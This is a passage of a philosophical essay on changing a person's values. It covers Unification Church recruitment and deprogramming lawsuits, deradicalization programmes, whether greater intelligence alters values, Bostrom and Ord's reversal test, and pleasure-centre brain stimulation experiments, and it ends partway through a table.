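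A person in this position may be able to justify inviting a conversion, even though she can't justify the conversion itself beforehand. Faulkner's example is Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow nation. For a Crow warrior, courage meant planting a stick in the ground during battle and refusing to retreat from it. After the Crow moved to a reservation, nobody could be brave in that way. Plenty Coups had dreamed of the chickadee, a bird that learns from others, and he came to see courage as listening and learning what his people needed to do to keep their land. He couldn't have reached this view by reasoning from the warrior's code, but he could reasonably hope that there was some new way to be Crow. Pascal likewise advised unbelievers to take holy water and have masses said, in the hope that faith would follow. Faulkner compares this to going to sleep, which people can prepare for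 but can't do just by deciding to.

People also create these conditions for others. In an example from Alasdair MacIntyre, an adult bribes a child with candy to play chess. At first the child has every reason to cheat, but with luck she comes to care about playing well. This seems harmless, although Faulkner thinks such changes work through imagination and emotion rather than reasoning. Faulkner also notes that social pressure can alter people's private judgments. A cult recruiter could use the same methods. But the child can lose interest in chess when the candy runs out, and nobody will monitor her constantly to prevent that.

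### What happened at the workshops

Members of the Unification Church followed some of their guests to the bathroom, as one of them later testified. Sociologists, psychologists and judges considered whether such methods amounted to brainwashing.

The sociologist Eileen Barker tracked more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend one of the Church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Barker (2011) recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that 90 per cent did not join, and that most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. The Spectator (1984), reviewing her book, reported that 10 per cent of the people who got as far as a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and 4 per cent were full-time members two years later.

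An American study, Galanter's *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), found much the same. Of the guests at a 21-day programme, 71 per cent dropped out after the first two days and 9 per cent eventually joined. Those who joined had weaker ties outside the group than those who dropped out later in the programme.

These figures refute the claim, which some parents heard from deprogrammers, that the Church's methods were irresistible and irreversible. They don't show that people joined freely. A method can be manipulative even if it fails on most people, and Galanter's finding about weak ties could mean that the Church's methods worked best on lonely people. Critics also pointed out that 4 per cent is a lot to recruit into full-time service from a weekend workshop. The high rate of departure is better evidence of freedom than the low rate of joining, because people who left on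 their own showed that they could reconsider.

Barker also thinks outsiders ignored an obvious explanation, the appeal of the church's religious teaching. In a later article, *The Unification Church*, Barker (2018) writes that this teaching drew a considerable number of converts and possibly played a significant part in attracting most of them. It offered an interpretation of the Bible and of all history, leading to the conclusion that a new Messiah would be born in Korea between 1917 and 1930 (Moon was born in 1920). Someone who joins because this argument persuades her is responding to what she takes to be reasons, even if most people would find it unconvincing.

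### The psychologists' report

The American Psychological Association set up a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion, led by the psychologist Margaret Singer, who believed that cults used mind control. According to a staff memo, Thomas's *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986*, most members of the responsible board at first thought the task force's report was good. They had changed their minds by the following May, and in the American Psychological Association's *APA BSERP Memorandum* (1987), the board refused to accept the report because it lacked "scientific rigor" and an even-handed approach.

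Two outside reviewers had harshly criticized the task force's report. Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi wrote that "brainwashing" was not a recognized theoretical concept and explained nothing. Jeffrey Fisher complained that the report relied on anecdotes and flawed studies, and that it sometimes seemed to use the deceptive persuasion techniques the task force was investigating.

The memo is good evidence that the task force failed to prove its claims, but it isn't evidence that they were false, because the board also said that it didn't have enough information to take a position. People have still cited the memo as proof that psychologists rejected the whole theory of brainwashing, and ICSA's *Mind Control in New Religious Movements* quotes an example. The Association was equally hesitant in court. In February 1987 it signed a brief in a case where former members were relying on Singer's theory, and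 about six weeks later it moved to withdraw from the case, according to CESNUR's *Documents on Brainwashing Controversies and the APA*.

### Deprogramming in court

In *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977), the parents of five adult members of the Unification Church asked a San Francisco judge for custody of their children in order to have them deprogrammed. He agreed, saying he had been influenced by the love he saw between parent and child. The California Court of Appeal overturned his orders for the two members who were still contesting them. It held that the state can't force treatment on adult believers unless they are "gravely disabled", meaning unable to provide for basic needs such as food and shelter. The court also asked how a judge could decide whether faith or coercion had changed someone's life without judging the faith itself. Saul's vision raises the same difficulty for a test based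 on reasons.

The other three had recanted during the case and consented to their parents' custody. Their lawyers had argued that the Church's converts knew their own minds. When one of the three, Underwood, dismissed the lawyers and signed a consent form, they told the court they couldn't tell whether she had done so freely.

The Supreme Court of California took up the opposite complaint in *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988). David Molko, a 27-year-old law graduate, was waiting for a bus in San Francisco in January 1979 when two men invited him to dinner. He asked if they had a religious connection, and they said no. That night they took him to a farm at Boonville, where he spent his days in exercises, lectures and discussions, and a group member went with him wherever he walked. When he asked to leave, they told him he could catch a bus at three in the morning but urged him to stay. On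 the twelfth day, someone told him that the group belonged to the Unification Church. He was angry but stayed, became a member and gave the Church $6,000. Months later, deprogrammers hired by his parents seized him as he left the California bar exam, and after three days with them he left the Church.

Molko and another former member, Tracy Leal, sued the Church for fraud. The Church admitted, for the sake of argument, that its members had lied about who they were, but said this no longer mattered because both had learned the truth before formally joining. Molko and Leal replied that by then the Church had made them incapable of refusing. The judges held that a jury could consider whether brainwashing exists, but didn't decide the question themselves. They contrasted a novice who knowingly enters a monastery with someone who undergoes coercive persuasion without knowing it. They also let the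 Church pursue a civil-rights claim against a man it accused of kidnapping and deprogramming Molko.

Molko's evidence about his own state of mind is weaker than it looks, because he described his time in the Church after spending three days with people whose job was to convince him that he had been a victim. As a member, he had known about the deception and accepted it. But outsiders could establish that recruiters had told him they weren't religious, whatever he thought about it, then or later.

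Courts examined deprogrammers' methods in the case of Jason Scott. His mother had left a Pentecostal church near Seattle, but her three eldest sons wanted to stay. The Seattle Times' *Court Upholds Damages In Kirkland Teen's Anti-Cult Case* (1998) reports that the deprogrammer Rick Ross subjected the two younger boys, aged 16 and 13, to deprogramming against their will. Scott, who was 18, resisted through five days of captivity. He escaped by pretending to accept his captors' views, according to The Seattle Times' *Supreme Court Rules Against Anti-Cult Network* (1999). A criminal jury acquitted Ross of unlawful imprisonment, but in 1995 a federal jury awarded Scott nearly $5 million. The Cult Awareness Network, whose volunteer had referred his mother to Ross, was liable for about $1.1 million of that and went bankrupt.

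The Ninth Circuit upheld the award against the network and refused to rehear the case. Judge Alex Kozinski, dissenting from that refusal in *Jason Scott v. Rick Ross* (1998), pointed out that parents may lawfully have a minor deprogrammed against his will. The law therefore treated the three brothers differently because of their ages, although the same man had tried to change the beliefs of all three.

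After the verdict, Scott told Christianity Today that he had felt "absolutely attacked in every direction", but he later changed his mind about his opponents. The Seattle Times' *New Twist In Anti-Cult Saga* (1996) reported that in December 1996 he made peace with his mother and with Ross, and settled with Ross for $5,000 and 200 hours of Ross's time as a consultant. His reconciliation doesn't make the kidnapping legitimate, just as Molko's decision to stay at Boonville didn't excuse the lie that got him there.

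Converts and deprogrammed former converts could both say that they had once been deluded and now saw clearly. Barker adds that people who went back to their movements after a failed deprogramming were often more fanatical than before. People who left voluntarily are more useful witnesses, because nobody had locked them up and argued with them first. The sociologist Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had left controversial religious movements this way. In 1984 he reported that about two-thirds felt wiser for the experience, and only 9 per cent said they had been duped or brainwashed. They may have had milder experiences than the people whose parents hired deprogrammers, but their answers suggest that some former members learned from their deprogrammers to call themselves brainwashed.

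### Changing extremists back

Governments face a similar problem with radicalization, the process by which a person comes to support political violence. Many run programmes that offer extremists counselling, religious debate, job training or help with family problems. Researchers distinguish deradicalization, in which someone gives up extremist beliefs, from disengagement, in which they give up violence but may keep the beliefs.

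Behaviour is easier to check, but the results are easy to misread because few people reoffend anyway. Thomas Renard found in 2020 that fewer than 5 per cent of people convicted of jihadist offences in Belgium had returned to terrorism. Suppose the true figure is 4 per cent. The staff of a programme that had no effect could then report that 96 per cent of its graduates had not returned to terrorism. A programme that halved the risk would prevent only two relapses among a hundred graduates, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 2024 James Lewis and colleagues reviewed research on programmes that manage each participant's case individually, and found too little sound evidence to say whether they work.

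Researchers mostly have to measure beliefs by asking people about them. David Webber and colleagues (2018) gave questionnaires to former Tamil Tigers in Sri Lankan detention. Over a year, extremism fell more among those who took part in a full rehabilitation programme than among those who received very little of it. This is some of the best evidence available, but detainees had an obvious reason to give moderate answers. The researchers also questioned former detainees after their release and found them less extreme than other Tamils in their communities. This second finding is more persuasive, although former fighters might still have worried about who would see their answers.

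People do lie in these situations, as Scott did to his captors. In 2014 a school in London referred a pupil, Ali Harbi Ali, to the British government's counter-radicalization scheme. In 2021 he murdered the MP David Amess. He told the jury he had known to nod and say yes so that the officials would leave him alone. A government review published in 2025 criticized how officials had handled his case.

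A programme that aims only at disengagement has less need to know what its participants really believe, and it interferes less with their freedom of thought. For example, a man who still wants a religious state but will no longer kill for it has kept a belief that the judges in *Katz* would have protected.

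## Whether greater intelligence alone would change what a person values

A treatment that only made people more intelligent may sound safer than recruitment or deprogramming, because it wouldn't aim to change what they care about. Suppose the composer's clinic offers her a treatment that would greatly improve her memory, reasoning and ability to plan, and promises that it won't affect her mood or ambition. She might finish the opera within a year, or she might think about it more clearly than ever before and decide not to write it.

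### How better thinking could change preferences

Greater intelligence would most obviously correct a person's mistakes about facts. A composer might write long operas because she wants her music to last. If she worked out that companies hardly ever revive long operas but that choirs keep singing short pieces for centuries, she would start writing for choirs. That would change only a derived preference, because she would still want her music to last.

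She might also notice that her values conflict. She despises composers who follow fashion, yet she wants audiences in two hundred years to love her work, and those audiences will have fashions of their own. Once she saw this, she would have to give up some of her contempt or some of her hope. Greater intelligence could help her see the conflict without determining how she resolved it, and she would probably keep whichever attitude mattered more to her.

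Finally, she might lose her fundamental wish for her music to last. She could have reasoned her way to a better value, or the treatment could have had a side effect on her brain. She might find it hard to tell which, since a clever person can usually think of reasons for whatever she has come to want.

### Whether reason favours particular values

David Hume thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. On this view, the treatment would make the composer better at getting what she wants, but reasoning would give her no new fundamental desires. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a related claim that a mind at any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. He was writing about artificial intelligence, and one of his examples is a machine that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

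In 1987 Michael Smith defended part of Hume's view, the claim that all motivation involves desire. But in *The Moral Problem* (1994) he argued that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. They become more rational partly by making their desires fit together better, which can give them new fundamental desires as well as remove old ones. Smith expected fully rational people to end up with the same desires about what to do in any given situation.

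Derek Parfit thought some preferences are irrational even if they fit with everything else a person wants. He imagined a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to anything that happens to him on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. He makes no factual mistake and knows that the agony will hurt. Parfit thought that what agony is like gives the man a reason to avoid it, whatever he wants. He also thought that people who reflected under ideal conditions would largely agree about such reasons.

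These views would predict different results if the clinic treated a thousand people with very different values. Hume would expect them to settle their disagreements about facts and pursue their remaining aims more effectively, sometimes against each other. Smith would expect their desires to become more alike if the treatment improved the right kind of reasoning. Parfit would expect their beliefs about what matters to become more alike, and their desires too if they responded rationally to those beliefs.

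Coherence alone probably would not produce agreement. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent Caligula, who wants to cause as much suffering as possible and has no conflicting desires. Better reasoning would only make him better at causing suffering. Smith could answer that such a man still misses a reason that a fully rational person would see, but then recognizing that reason, rather than coherence, would produce the agreement.

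Bostrom argues that his thesis could be true even if Parfit is right. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and the man who ignores Tuesdays could have all of these. He adds that an agent might lack some further ability that people need to grasp moral facts. A forum post, *the domain of orthogonality*, objects that if moral truths motivate whoever understands them, they would rule out a large share of the combinations of goals and intelligence. That follows if intelligence is enough to understand them, which Bostrom doesn't grant.

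The orthogonality thesis is also only about which minds are possible. A very tall person with tiny feet is possible, but a hormone that made a child taller would make her feet grow too. Intelligence and values could be similarly linked in human brains. Bostrom himself warns that enhancing a digital copy of a human mind could easily corrupt its values. Predicting what would happen to the composer requires evidence about people.

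### Intelligent children and their later politics

Nobody has yet made adults much more intelligent and recorded what happened to their values, so researchers have compared people who already differ in intelligence. Deary, Batty and Gale (2008), in *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults*, followed 7,070 people born in Britain in 1970. At age 30, those who scored higher on intelligence tests at age 10 tended to be more socially liberal, less racist, more in favour of mothers working and more trusting of democracy. Educational qualifications explained part of this link, but social class, measured by occupation, explained none of it.

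The title calls these attitudes "enlightened", which assumes that they are the right ones. Most educated British people held them in 2000, and intelligent people may simply be quicker to learn which opinions their peers respect.

Parents could also explain the link, if they pass on both their politics and an advantage in tests. *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* (Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares siblings from a sample of over 300 biological and adoptive families in Minnesota. The children had taken IQ tests at about 15 and answered questions about politics in their early thirties. In the whole sample, which included parents, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the IQ test (about 15 points) were 0.35 standard deviations further left on a combined political scale. Between siblings,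 the difference was 0.26. If intelligence causes all of that difference, 15 extra points would move someone from the middle of the political range to further left than about 60% of people.

Siblings also inherit different genetic variants by chance. Edwards and colleagues gave each person a polygenic score, which adds up the estimated effects of many variants on test performance, and used it to re-estimate the effect of intelligence. The estimate was 0.54 after they allowed for the parents' scores. This is probably too high, because they calculated that their method had only a 40 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.3, and studies with so little power tend to reach statistical significance only when they overestimate an effect. When they also allowed for education and income, none of the genetic estimates was statistically significant. The same variants might also affect politics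 in other ways, for example by making people more open to new experiences.

The political questions don't separate values from beliefs about facts. One statement, that obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues for children to learn, is about values. Another is that the government spends too little on Social Security, and two people with identical values could disagree about that because they expect different results from the spending. Some of the difference between siblings' answers may therefore come from one sibling knowing more, as Hume would expect.

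If intelligence led people towards the correct values, its effects should also be fairly similar everywhere. But in two earlier reviews of the research, over 90 per cent of the variation in results came from differences between studies rather than chance. One of these reviews found that intelligent people were very slightly more conservative about economics, while Edwards and colleagues found the opposite in Minnesota. They speculate that intelligent Americans who moved left over social issues then adopted the economic views of their new allies. People do adopt their party's views. Only 37 per cent of Republican activists supported price controls before Richard Nixon introduced them, and 82 per cent did afterwards.

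The link with authoritarianism is stronger and more consistent, which may give Parfit's view some support. But Edwards and colleagues warn against drawing such conclusions, because intelligence might change people's politics by changing their interests or by helping them identify prestigious opinions.

### Clever people on opposite sides

Better reasoning could also help people defend the values they already have. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Dan Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an imaginary experiment. In one version, a rash improved in 223 of the 298 patients who used a new skin cream and in 107 of the 128 who didn't. That is 75 per cent of those who used the cream and 84 per cent of those who didn't, but most people concluded that it worked because 223 is more than 107. People who were good with numbers were more likely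 to see that patients did better without the cream, whatever their politics.

Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime. They did better when the correct answer suited their politics. The gap was 25 percentage points among those who were bad with numbers and 45 among those who were good with them. Kahan's explanation was that skilled people checked the arithmetic only when the obvious answer was unwelcome.

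This result would be strong evidence that people use intelligence to serve their existing loyalties, but it may not be reliable. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. Even if Kahan's team was right, they measured how people interpret evidence on one question, and a person who reasons this way at 40 could still change her values by 50. A safer conclusion is that skill with numbers doesn't reliably bring people with opposing values together.

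### Drugs that change moral choices

Brain chemistry can affect how people weigh others' interests without giving them any new argument. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (2015), Crockett, Siegel and colleagues gave healthy volunteers either a single dose of a drug or a placebo. Each volunteer then made 172 choices between less money with fewer electric shocks and more money with more shocks. The volunteer always got the money, but in half of the choices a stranger got the shocks. The researchers carried out one of the choices.

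They described each person's choices with a number called κ (kappa), which measures aversion to harm. Leaving out an adjustment for how people treat losses, the formula is:

Value of switching = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

A person with a κ of 0 would accept any number of shocks for money. A person is indifferent when the two parts are equal, so she prices one shock at κ ÷ (1 − κ). If money is measured in pounds, a κ of 0.25 gives a price of about 33p, and a κ of 0.375 gives 60p.

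In the first experiment, which had 89 participants, volunteers who took a placebo needed 35p to accept a shock themselves and 44p to give one to a stranger. Those who took citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the effect of serotonin, needed 60p and 73p. The drug didn't alter how much the shocks hurt, and the volunteers couldn't tell whether they had taken it.

It isn't clear that citalopram made people care more about others, since it also made them more reluctant to hurt themselves. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, a 2013 review, discusses the hypothesis that serotonin makes people hold back when they expect something unpleasant. The effect of one dose wears off, so it is more like a mood than a lasting change in values.

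In the second experiment, 86 volunteers took a placebo or levodopa, which raises dopamine levels. Those on placebo were more reluctant to hurt a stranger than themselves, and those on levodopa weren't. This result was barely statistically significant, and a simpler count of the shocks people chose showed no significant effect. *Dopamine Boosts Motivation for Prosocial Effort in Parkinson's Disease* seems to report the opposite. Its 37 patients worked harder for rewards for themselves than for someone else, but the gap was smaller when they were on their dopamine medication. The two results may be compatible, because in each case dopamine reduced the difference between how people treated themselves and others, whichever they favoured without the drug.

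Other drugs have also had mixed results. *Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others* describes a trial with 180 adults in which the hormone oxytocin made people less willing to endorse harming someone for the greater good. Earlier work suggested that the sedative lorazepam made people more willing to endorse such harm. But Martinez, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave 81 volunteers a small dose and found no significant change, as reported in *Acute lorazepam administration does not significantly affect moral attitudes or judgments*.

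These experiments matter for cognitive enhancement because some drugs that people take to concentrate, such as methylphenidate, also act on dopamine. A pill could improve the composer's memory and also change how much she minds neglecting her friends. If so, the pill would have changed both her intelligence and her values, but neither change would have caused the other.

### Agar's case against radical enhancement

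The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but objects to radical enhancement, which would raise people's abilities far beyond current human limits. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he argues that radical enhancement would cut people off from what they now value. Much of what people care about, including friendships, sports and music, suits creatures with roughly human abilities. After a large enough increase in intelligence, the composer might find *The Marriage of Figaro* as simple as a nursery rhyme and her husband's conversation much like a toddler's. She would probably have absorbing new interests, but she doesn't care about them now.

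Agar compares such changes to the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*. The aliens can truthfully tell people that they will be content after the change, but people still have good reason to run.

One reply is that children go through something similar. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, point out that growing up profoundly changes a child's mind and that nobody thinks this is bad for the child. They suggest that adults might also benefit from continuing to grow, even if they became rather different people. But a six-year-old has few long-term projects to abandon, while the composer has spent six years on an opera. The adults who approve of a child's growing up are also judging by adult values, whereas nobody around the composer has the values she would acquire.

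Bostrom and Ord also imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, humour or music. This is a good reason to think the composer might be missing something wonderful. But as an answer to Agar, it relies on later approval, because it is modern humans who think poetry was worth it.

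Agar may exaggerate how much a person would lose. Adults who read difficult novels can still enjoy playing with a toddler, and mathematicians fall in love with people who can't follow their work. Wanting one's music to last also doesn't seem to depend on finding it difficult to compose. His argument is most convincing for activities people enjoy for the challenge. If the composer could write a flawless opera in an afternoon, she might still want it to last but no longer want to spend her life composing.

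### If intelligence grew and values stayed the same

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu fear the opposite outcome, in which people become more intelligent and no kinder. They argued in a 2008 paper, and later in *Unfit for the Future* (2012), that it is much easier to do great harm than great good, and that advances in knowledge let ever smaller groups do it. Some invented numbers show why they are worried. If one person in a hundred million would like to cause a global catastrophe, there are about 80 such people among eight billion. Suppose that only one person in 10,000 is clever enough to manage it, and that cleverness and malice are unrelated:

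Expected number of people both willing and able = 80 × 0.0001 = 0.008

If enhancement made one person in a hundred clever enough, the number would rise to 0.8 without anyone becoming more malicious. Persson and Savulescu conclude that moral improvement should keep pace with cognitive improvement. They think researchers should look for biological ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, alongside ordinary moral education.

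The same calculation leaves out the good that more intelligent people could do. Bostrom and Ord argue that such people would be better at stopping pandemics and noticing dangers that nobody yet understands. Which effect is larger depends on whether a given threat is easier to defend against than to create, which probably varies by threat.

John Harris objected that a treatment making people unable to do wrong would take away a valuable freedom. He also argued that better reasoning is the best way to improve conduct. The first objection is weaker against a treatment that only made people somewhat kinder, since many people are already kind without seeming less free. The second depends on the kind of evidence described above, which so far gives it little support.

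Agreeing on what counts as moral improvement is a harder problem. A person who thinks it is always wrong to harm the innocent might welcome the effect of oxytocin, while a utilitarian, who wants to do the most good overall, might think the drug had made people worse. Someone choosing such a treatment for herself would have to judge it by the moral views it would alter.

### The reversal test

Opponents of enhancement may also be attached to how things are. Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. In one study they cite, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those who already had very reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred to keep it, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3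 per cent preferred to keep their service, and 5.8 per cent chose the very reliable one.

Bostrom and Ord test for status quo bias by asking someone who thinks it would be bad overall to increase some quantity, such as human intelligence, whether it would be good to reduce it. If she thinks that would be bad too, she must believe that the present level is better than any slightly higher or lower one. Few possible levels can have that property, so it would be a surprising coincidence if people happened to be at one of them. She therefore needs to explain why they are, and if she can't, Bostrom and Ord suspect her of bias.

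Bostrom and Ord consider several reasons someone might give for keeping human intelligence at its current level, and they think none is sufficient. Evolution may have set the level correctly, as it probably did for the size of the heart, but people no longer live as their ancestors did, and evolution did not select for happiness. Changing the level might be too burdensome, which may be why the United States hasn't adopted the metric system. The change might be risky, although the results could also be better than anyone expects. Or it might benefit only a different sort of person from those alive now.

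Bostrom and Ord strengthen the argument with a double reversal test. Suppose a poison gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage, and scientists can offset it exactly with a permanent genetic treatment. Most people would accept the treatment. Years later the poison begins to disappear. Because the treatment is permanent, everyone will become more intelligent than before. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that if people should let their intelligence rise in this case, they also have a strong reason to raise it when there has never been any poison.

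The test doesn't always favour change. For example, people who had taken growth hormone to offset something that was making them shrink might sensibly stop once that cause was gone, because their doors and clothes were made for their old height. Bostrom and Ord also concede that the test is less decisive for very large changes. Clarke (2016) argues that it is useful in fewer situations than they think, and that they overlooked a way to meet its burden of proof.

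### When the standard changes too

The test uses one fixed standard to compare different levels of a quantity. That is reasonable for height, because growing four inches would hardly change what a person cares about. The test fails when the quantity is part of the standard, because changing the quantity also changes the standard.

Suppose the composer's ambition is at level 5 on some scale, and that people at every level rate lives by how well they fit their own ambition. A perfect fit scores 8, and the score falls by the square of the distance:

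| Life with ambition at | Rated by a person at 4 | Rated by a person at 5 | Rated by a person at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 6 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

The composer thinks that both more and less ambition would be worse, so under Bostrom and Ord's test she must explain why her current level would be best. Her explanation is that people at 4 and 6 would say the same about their own levels, so it is no coincidence that hers looks best to her. This doesn't prove that 5 is the right level, but it removes the reason to suspect she is mistaken about which life is better by her own standard.

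The double test fails in the same way. If an illness were going to lower her ambition to 4, she would take a permanent treatment to keep it at 5. If the illness later went away and her ambition was about to rise to 6, she could consistently ask the clinic to reverse the treatment, which is quite unlike poisoning the water.

Bostrom and Ord come close to this point in discussing an experiment in which students randomly received either a mug or a chocolate bar and could then swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord allow that the students may have become attached to their gifts, which wouldn't be irrational, and they set such cases aside to look for errors. A person's attachment to her own values seems more like the students' attachment to their mugs than like a mistake about electricity prices. People with higher-order preferences against their own values are an exception.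 If the composer is ashamed of her ambition, she already has a standard by which 4 might be better than 5.

How well the test works for intelligence therefore depends on whether greater intelligence changes values. If Hume is right and the treatment has no side effects, the composer will judge the result by the same fundamental preferences as before, so the test fairly challenges her reluctance. If Agar is right, a large increase in intelligence would also replace the preferences she judges by. She could still use the test on consequences that she would judge the same way before and after. For example, if she fears that a quicker mind would keep her awake at night, she can ask herself whether she would sleep better with a slower one.

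## Contentment that removes the wish to go back

If a quicker mind kept the composer awake at night, she would have a reason to ask the clinic to undo the change. The treatment that would make her content might never give her such a reason. Hardly any of the clinic's former patients ask for their old temperament back. That may be because the treatment is good for them, or because it removed whatever would have made them ask.

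### Why nobody asks

The argument for the less flattering explanation has three premises:

1. People reverse a change in themselves only if they are dissatisfied or see some other reason to.
2. The treatment removes a patient's dissatisfaction, however her life is going.
3. It also dulls her response to reasons.

If all three are true, a patient has no motive to reverse the treatment, whether or not it was good for her. The argument depends on both of the last two premises. A man who feels wonderful on a drug may still stop taking it when his doctor shows him a scan of his liver. Another man who can't follow the doctor's explanation may stop because he feels ill.

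How well the premises hold depends on what the clinic does to people's moods. It could raise a patient's usual mood while preserving her ups and downs, keep her at one blissful level, or stimulate her brain's reward system directly.

### A higher baseline

A person's hedonic baseline is the level of mood she tends to return to after good or bad events. Qualia Computing's *Information-Sensitive Gradients of Bliss* (2016) attributes it largely to genes and how they interact with stress, and notes that no licensed antidepressant reliably produces permanent bliss.

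The philosopher David Pearce wants to raise everyone's baseline mood, mainly by editing genes. According to the EA Forum profile *David Pearce*, he thinks abolishing suffering is technically feasible and would be compatible with many different values. In a 2025 abstract on HedWeb, he describes a future in which people's moods still rise and fall with events but never become unpleasant.

Suppose the composer's mood is 3 after a good rehearsal and −3 after a bad one, and a treatment adds 6 to both. Her mood would then be 9 after a good rehearsal and 3 after a bad one. The gap is still 6, so she would still prefer good rehearsals and might still work to get them. Premise 2 is therefore only partly true of Pearce's design, because she would no longer be miserable but would still be disappointed by days that were less delightful than others.

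She could learn much less from her moods about the treatment itself. Her worst day with it would feel as good as her best day without it, so she would never want to reverse it just to feel better. She would need some other reason, such as minding that she had stopped work on the opera. If Pearce is right that a higher baseline would not change people's values, she could still have such a reason, and premise 3 would be false.

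Under uniform bliss, by contrast, she would feel 9 after every rehearsal, and even after a fire at the opera house. In principle she could still recognize a reason to respond to the fire, but most people have to mind a danger at least a little before they act on it. Pearce doesn't advocate uniform bliss. In an extract in Qualia Computing's *Low-Dose Ibogaine for Hedonic Tone Augmentation*, he suggests that undifferentiated bliss appeals to almost no one partly because people expect to lose themselves in it.

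### Wanting without liking

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, were looking for places in the brain where a small electric current would influence a rat's behaviour. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* describes how rats kept returning to the corner of a box where they had received the current. When the researchers gave them a lever that switched it on, some pressed it more than 1,000 times an hour, and some chose it over food. Olds soon called these brain areas "pleasure centers".

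The neuroscientist Kent Berridge thinks this name was probably a mistake, because an animal can be driven towards something it doesn't enjoy. To measure enjoyment separately, he watches animals' faces. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Berridge and Robinson, in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, recall expecting rats to lick their lips less after losing nearly all their dopamine. The rats stopped looking for food, but they still licked their lips as much as ever when researchers put sugar in their mouths. Rats stimulated with electrodes ate at least four times as much as usual without seeming to like the food any better, and some gaped and shook their heads as if the sugar were bitter.

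Berridge and Robinson conclude that the brain has a large system for "wanting" and a smaller, more fragile one for "liking". They put "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from ordinary, goal-directed desire. A recovering addict can sincerely want to stay off a drug and still "want" it intensely when he sees a syringe. Repeated use can make the "wanting" system overreact for years, even if the drug has become less pleasant. This may be what happened to Flanagan, who kept using while sincerely wishing not to.

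Evidence from people supports the same conclusion. Drugs that suppress dopamine can reduce how much people want cocaine without reducing how much they say they enjoy it. Lip-licking is a narrower measure, since a rat's reaction to sugar may reveal little about a composer's contentment. But Berridge's theory creates a difficulty for the clinic even if some of its details are wrong. If patients keep coming back for another dose, the treatment may have made them happy, or it may only have made them want the next dose.

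Patients might not be able to tell the clinic which it was, because they could be wrong about whether they are enjoying themselves. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, suggest that a person may mistake strong "wanting" for pleasure, partly because the wanting makes everything around him seem attractive.

### Robert Heath's patients

In the 1950s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath began putting electrodes in the brains of institutionalized patients at Tulane University. One of them, known as B-19, was a depressed 24-year-old gay man with a history of drug abuse. Heath gave him a button that activated the electrodes. He pressed it about 1,500 times in three hours and protested when the session ended.

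Heath wrote that B-19 had feelings of pleasure and warmth, but Berridge and Kringelbach point out that he never quoted B-19 as saying so. The current made B-19 want sex and more current, and it didn't replace sex for him. The missing quotation is weak evidence that he felt no pleasure, especially since Heath usually described his patients' feelings for them, and Berridge and Kringelbach accept that some electrodes may produce real pleasure. But Heath's account is also weak evidence that B-19 enjoyed the current.

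Heath was also trying to change B-19's sexual orientation, which would have been value editing. proto.life's *The Shocking Thing About the Brain* (2018) reports that he stimulated B-19 while the young man watched pornography and spent time with a prostitute. He also tested LSD and bulbocapnine on Black prisoners in Louisiana who didn't know what they were taking, allegedly for the CIA. In another project, Heath put electrodes in 19 people with schizophrenia and said that 13 had clearly improved. According to The New York Review of Books, he had no adequate control group, and two subjects died of brain abscesses after the surgery. Baumeister (2000), in *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*, found that nearly all published accounts were admiring for almost twenty years, until sharp public criticism began in the early 1970s.

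A later case shows more clearly how stimulation can trap someone. In 1986, Russell Portenoy and other doctors reported in the journal *Pain* on a middle-aged American woman who had an electrode implanted to relieve chronic pain. According to Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, she found the stimulation erotic, turned it up almost to full power and spent whole days pressing the button. She lost interest in her husband and children, often neglected to wash, had an irregular heartbeat several times, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. After two years, her family pressured her to seek help. The doctors wrote that she sometimes begged her family to keep the device from her, and then demanded it back.

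She was dissatisfied and could see reasons to stop, so neither premise 2 nor premise 3 was true of her. She acted on those reasons for a while, but went back to the button because the urge to press it was stronger. Direct stimulation can therefore keep a person from reversing a change even when she is not content.

### "A little happier"

Some people seem to enjoy brain stimulation. Nautilus describes a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system. After he had the battery changed in Tübingen, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety from 1 to 10.

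| Volts | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | none |
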